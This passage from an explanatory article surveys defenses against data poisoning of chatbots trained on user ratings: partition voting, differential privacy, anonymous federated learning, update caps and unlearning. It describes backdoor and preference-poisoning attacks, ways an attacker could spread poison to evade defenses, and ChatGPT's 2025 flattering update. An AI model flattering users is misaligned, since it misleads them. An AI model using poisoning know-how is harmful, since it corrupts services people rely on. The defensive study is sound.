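Using more rounds also weakens privacy. Within one round, Xhemrishi and colleagues choose the groups so that nobody can work out an individual's update from the group totals. But late in training, each participant's model changes little from one round to the next. The server could then combine totals from different rounds almost as if they came from the same one, and might be able to isolate an individual's update. The team leaves this problem open.

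The method suits a few hospitals or companies better than millions of phones, which take part in only some rounds. It also needs trusted test data and, like other accuracy tests, can miss a narrow attack. Each group has to be large enough to hide its members but small enough for one attacker to noticeably change the group's result.

### Anonymous participants with certified data

Most secure aggregation systems hide what participants send but not who they are. Sometimes taking part reveals something private. For example, if a hospital trains a model on data from people with a certain illness, the list of participants shows who has that illness.

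Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi, in *AnoFel*, designed a system that hides both. It tries to keep out poisoners by checking where their data came from:

1. A trusted source, such as a hospital or the maker of a fitness tracker, signs the participant's dataset.
2. The participant registers by publishing a sealed version of the dataset and a proof that one of the approved sources signed it, without revealing which one.
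3. In each round, the participant's device trains the model and sends an encrypted update, with a proof that it came from someone who has registered.
4. A committee adds up the encrypted updates, adds noise and decrypts only the total.

Nobody can match an update to a registration or a person unless they can see network addresses, which AnoFel doesn't hide. To pose as fifty participants, an attacker needs fifty signed datasets, and no approved source would sign invented data.

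AnoFel adds a moderate delay for small models. With 512 participants and a picture-recognition task, a device needed less than 3 seconds to register and about 8 seconds per round, and AnoFel's own work took 46% of that round time. The noise that protects the finished model was a bigger drawback, lowering accuracy by at most 0.22% on handwritten digits but by 8% to 12% on the hardest set of pictures.

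AnoFel's protection against poisoning depends on the generous assumption that everyone who registers successfully then trains honestly on the signed data. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi allow for cheating only during registration. The proof in step 3 shows that the sender has registered, but not that the update came from the signed dataset. Someone with one genuine dataset could therefore register properly and send a poisoned update, and anonymity would make that person hard to find.

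A signature also can't show that the data means what it seems to mean. A fitness tracker will sign a day's steps even if its owner strapped it to a dog. Ratings are even harder to verify, because an app can certify that someone pressed the thumbs-up button, but no hospital or manufacturer can certify that the person liked the answer.

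## Limiting the damage of poison that goes undetected

Neither filters nor proofs can catch every false rating, so a service should expect to train on some poison. It can still limit how much a few false ratings change the model, test each new version before release, and repair a bad version after release.

### Letting many models vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the effect of poison without looking for it:

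1. Compute a hash of each submission and use it to sort the submissions into *K* groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Put every question to all *K* models and give the answer with the most votes.

Each submission belongs to one group, so a poisoned one can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. If the leading answer has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the result withstands

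⌊ (*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 2 ⌋

poisoned submissions, or one fewer if the lead is an even number and the runner-up wins ties.

Suppose 100 models answer a question about tiredness. Seventy suggest more sleep, 22 recommend the vitamin seller's brand and eight say something else. Switching 23 votes from sleep to the brand would narrow the result to 47 to 45, and switching a 24th would produce a tie. So poison did not decide this answer unless the service received at least 24 poisoned submissions. A real attack would probably need more, because this calculation assumes that a single poisoned submission completely controls its model.

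The guarantee can never exceed half the number of models. Adding models raises that limit but leaves each one with less training data, as results on two image datasets show.

| Training data | Groups | Accuracy | Poisoned pictures that half of the test answers withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 everyday pictures | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
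| 50,000 everyday pictures | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Other methods may not be able to do much better than voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs *n* clean examples to get an answer right and the service has *N* examples, no method can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible, voting comes within a constant factor of this limit. The conjecture also implies that obscure subjects are hard to protect. If a model needs 50 honest ratings to learn about a vitamin brand and the service has 200, the limit is about four poisoned ratings.

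### Counting people instead of submissions

Hashing each rating's content spreads the seller's 300 ratings over many groups. If the service hashes the account number instead, all 300 go into the same group and can corrupt only one model. The same lead of 48 votes then withstands 23 malicious accounts, no matter how many ratings each one sends.

The service needs the account number to choose the group, but it can delete the number afterwards and keep only the group. With a million contributors and 500 groups, about 2,000 people share each group number. The service has to keep using the same hash key, though, because if it changed the key every week, a seller who spread the ratings over 20 weeks could reach 20 groups.

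A group number is still a rough identifier. If only one of those 2,000 people asks about a certain rare disease, the group number and the subject together link that person's conversations.

### Cheaper votes for language models

If a company pretrained 500 chatbots, each on a five-hundredth of the data, all of them would be bad. Fine-tuning is more promising because every model can start from the same pretrained one, but the company still has to run all 500 for every answer.

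In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 examples of a model choosing software tools into 500 groups. They trained a small add-on to a 1-billion-parameter model on each group, then had the resulting models vote on which tool to use. For half of the test requests, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to change the system's choice. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. But one processor running the models in turn took 150 seconds to answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Training only the last three layers made answering about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the minimum number of poisoned examples fell to 163.

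Ordinary conversation is harder to protect than a choice of tools, because changing one word affects every word after it. With human preference data split into 20 groups, basic voting could guarantee only about the first six tokens of a reply against one poisoned comparison, and on average less than one token against nine. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also calculate how much poison an attacker needs to produce a particular harmful passage. That is closer to what a service wants to know about the vitamin seller, since changes in wording hardly matter as long as the chatbot doesn't promote the brand.

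Voting also worked well against an actual attack. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or Starbucks. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against a vote of 20 models. The formal guarantee covers far less poison than that. One likely reason voting helped is that each model saw only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples, and an attack's success often depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

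Sharing most of the training between the models takes less computation. In a variant designed to resist false labels, Levine and Feizi train one network on all the pictures without their labels, then train only a small final classifier on each group's labels. With 1,000 groups, the vote classified 89.0% of the everyday pictures correctly, and half of its answers withstood 392 false labels.

A service could build a reward model this way. One language model would process the rated conversations, and 1,000 small final layers would each learn from a different group of contributors. This would take little more computation than training a single reward model. However, the guarantee applies only if attackers control nothing but the labels. A chatbot's users also write the prompts, so the shared language model must not learn from their conversations. The guarantee would also cover only the predicted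 rating of one response, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on thousands of such predictions.

Two other papers try to get stronger guarantees from voting. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the internals of the trained networks to calculate how much damage false labels could do.

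### Limiting each example's influence

Differential privacy keeps a result nearly the same with or without any one contribution, so it also limits what one poisoned example can do. The usual method for training, DP-SGD, changes each training step. If example *i* would change the model by *g*ᵢ, and the service processes *B* examples at once, the step becomes

(1/*B*) [ Σ *g*ᵢ / max(1, |*g*ᵢ|/*C*) + noise ].

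The division shortens any change longer than *C*, and random noise proportional to *C* hides what remains of any single example's effect. The service adds this noise during training, so it receives the true ratings, unlike when devices add the noise.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved how the protection weakens as an attacker adds more poison. In the simplest case, *k* poisoned examples can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most

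*e*^(*k*ε).

Suppose that without poison, training has a 1% chance of producing a chatbot that favours the seller's brand.

| Poisoned examples | Highest possible chance at ε = 0.1 | Highest possible chance at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 20% |
| 10 | 2.7% | No limit |
| 50 | No limit | No limit |

In practice, protection can be much better than this. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to classify 67,349 short texts as positive or negative. They planted a backdoor triggered by the nonsense word "cf" and measured how often it worked.

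| Poisoned examples | Ordinary training | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

At ε = 8, the theorem offers practically no protection against even one poisoned example, yet the method almost completely blocked an attack that used 67. Waheed and colleagues explain that once the service limits each example's effect, a few unusual examples can't do much, though thousands that push the same way still can. They also cite an analysis that attributes the benefit entirely to shortening the changes, and another that found private models could be easier to poison than ordinary ones. A company that cares only about poisoning might therefore shorten the changes and leave out the noise, though it would lose the privacy guarantee.

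Leaving out the noise would also avoid some loss of quality. In this experiment, accuracy fell by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 at ε = 1. The loss can be far larger when a company trains a whole model this way. Sinha and McKenna (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that Google's private model of that name performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The model scored 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for an ordinary Google model of the same size, according to its technical report, also called *VaultGemma* (2025).

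### When a privacy guarantee needs a link

VaultGemma's guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens separately, so the model may still learn someone's secret, or a poisoner's false claim, if it appears in many sequences. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user's data as a whole would be better wherever the company can tell which data belongs to whom.

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) applied this stronger guarantee to language models because one user may supply thousands of examples. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a set of company emails for tests, in which the median sender had two emails and one sender had 5,049.

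One of the two methods tested draws a random batch of users, averages the changes from each user's examples, and limits the length of each user's average. The seller's 300 ratings then have no more influence than another person's single rating could have. The guarantee now applies per account, so *k* is 1 instead of 300. But to calculate each average, the service has to know which ratings came from the same account, so this stronger guarantee of privacy in the finished model requires a link between ratings that the weaker one doesn't.

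How long the service must keep examples linked to users depends on the method. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) compares two methods, both of which first limit the number of examples from each user. In one, the service samples individual examples and adds extra noise, so it can delete the account numbers before training. In the other, it samples whole users, so it must keep the examples grouped by user until training ends. Sampling whole users usually gave better results.

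Anonymous credentials could enforce the initial limit without linking ratings to people. If each person can send only 20 ratings a week, nobody can contribute more than 1,040 in a year, even though the service can't tell who sent which ratings. The service could add enough noise to mask the effect of 1,040 ratings from one person, but that much noise might keep the model from learning much.

Adding noise to each rating separately has a similar problem. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) calculate that if a service randomly flipped preferences to protect all of a person's ratings at ε = 1, each rating from someone who gave 100 would keep its true value only 50.25% of the time. Their method instead groups ratings by user and becomes more accurate as people contribute more. It also removes users whose ratings push the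 model in an unusual direction, so it may also remove people who sincerely hold minority views.

### Trusted data, caps and delays

A service can also mix its users' ratings with examples that users can't influence, such as answers written by its own staff. The financial news experiment by Hillel and colleagues suggested that honest data about other subjects does little against a narrow attack, so a service that wants to protect its advice about vitamins needs trusted examples about vitamins.

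A cap on changes is easier to apply to many subjects. Suppose the chatbot recommends the seller's brand in 5% of its answers about tiredness, and the company rejects any update that more than doubles that share. One poisoned update could raise it to 10%, and four monthly updates in a row could raise it to 80%. To prevent this, the company should compare each update with a fixed older version as well as the latest one. A cap also slows justified changes, for example after a rival brand recalls contaminated pills.

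The company might hold new ratings for a month before training on them so that it can screen them by account. The delay also gives it time to hear complaints and see whether a surge of enthusiasm lasts.

### What OpenAI's release tests missed

Tests before release help only if they measure the right behaviour. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter users, passed its pre-release tests. That case involved no known attacker.

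ChatGPT learns from several reward signals, covering qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal from users' ratings, changed the chatbot's memory and included newer training data. OpenAI believes that each change looked useful by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

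The trial with a small group of users could not correct this, because OpenAI judged the new version partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good scores and released the update.

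Two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and the rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when the trial results look good.

A test for flattery would not catch the vitamin seller, and no company can write a test for every brand. But a company could ask the old and new versions of the system the same 20,000 everyday questions and look for large differences. If a brand appeared in 5% of the old version's answers about tiredness and 30% of the new version's, staff would know to investigate it even if they had never suspected vitamins. They would still have to decide whether the change was an improvement.

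### Cleaning up after an attack

Influence functions can help staff trace bad answers back to the ratings behind them. *Delta-Influence* (2024) combines this kind of tracing with a way to remove the poison's effect.

The simplest repair is to go back to a version from before the attack and repeat the later training without the false ratings. This works only if the company kept the old version and all the later data. If the seller sent a few ratings a week for a year, the last clean version may be too old to be much use.

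Retraining also fails if the company misses some of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), researchers manipulated 1% of a training set, then retrained the model without the part of the poison they assumed a defender had found. Even when that part was 80% of the poison, the rest preserved the harmful effects. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that the new model can learn the backdoor again from the leftover poison.

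*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the existing model to remove the influence of chosen examples, which takes much less computation than retraining. It can sometimes work with an incomplete list of the poisoned examples. In the same benchmark, a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a backdoor when the defender had identified only 10% of the poison, probably because all the poisoned examples relied on the same trigger. It failed completely against an attack that made the model confuse two classes of pictures. It also made the model less accurate, though Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

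Unlearning is unreliable even with a complete list of the poisoned data. *MUBox* (2025) found that unlearning's success against known poison varied widely with the type of attack. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes a study in which Pawelczyk and colleagues concluded that unlearning cannot fully clean a poisoned model.

The repair therefore depends heavily on the share of the poison the company can find. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) calls this share γ and notes that the task gets harder as γ falls. Removing the link between ratings and accounts can lower γ considerably.

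Suppose the seller sent 180 thumbs-up for answers that named the brand and 120 thumbs-down for answers that suggested a rival or a visit to the doctor. Staff can find the first 180 by searching for the brand, but the other 120 look like ordinary dissatisfaction. Unless those 120 arrived in a noticeable burst, a company without links can find only 60% of the poison. With links, it can use each rating it recognises to find the rest of that account's ratings. The table assumes that the seller divided the two kinds randomly among the accounts.

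| How the seller sent the 300 ratings | False ratings missed without links | False ratings missed with links |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 120 | 0 |
| 50 accounts, six ratings each | 120 | About 1 |
| 150 accounts, two ratings each | 120 | About 48 |
| 300 accounts, one rating each | 120 | 120 |

Even a few linked ratings per account make a large difference. But the search for the brand also finds sincere customers, so the company would have to check each account before deleting everything that account had sent.

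Group numbers from a voting system would help too. If all 180 thumbs-up came from group 217 of 500, they almost certainly came from one account. The company could delete the whole group and retrain only that group's model. It would lose the ratings of about 2,000 people, but it would also remove the 120 false ratings it couldn't recognise.

A company with no links at all could delete every rating about tiredness or vitamins from the months of the attack. If that meant losing 2,000 honest ratings out of a million, the chatbot would hardly get worse. But if an attack spread its false ratings over hundreds of political subjects, deleting every rating on those subjects would remove much of what the chatbot had learned about politics from honest users.
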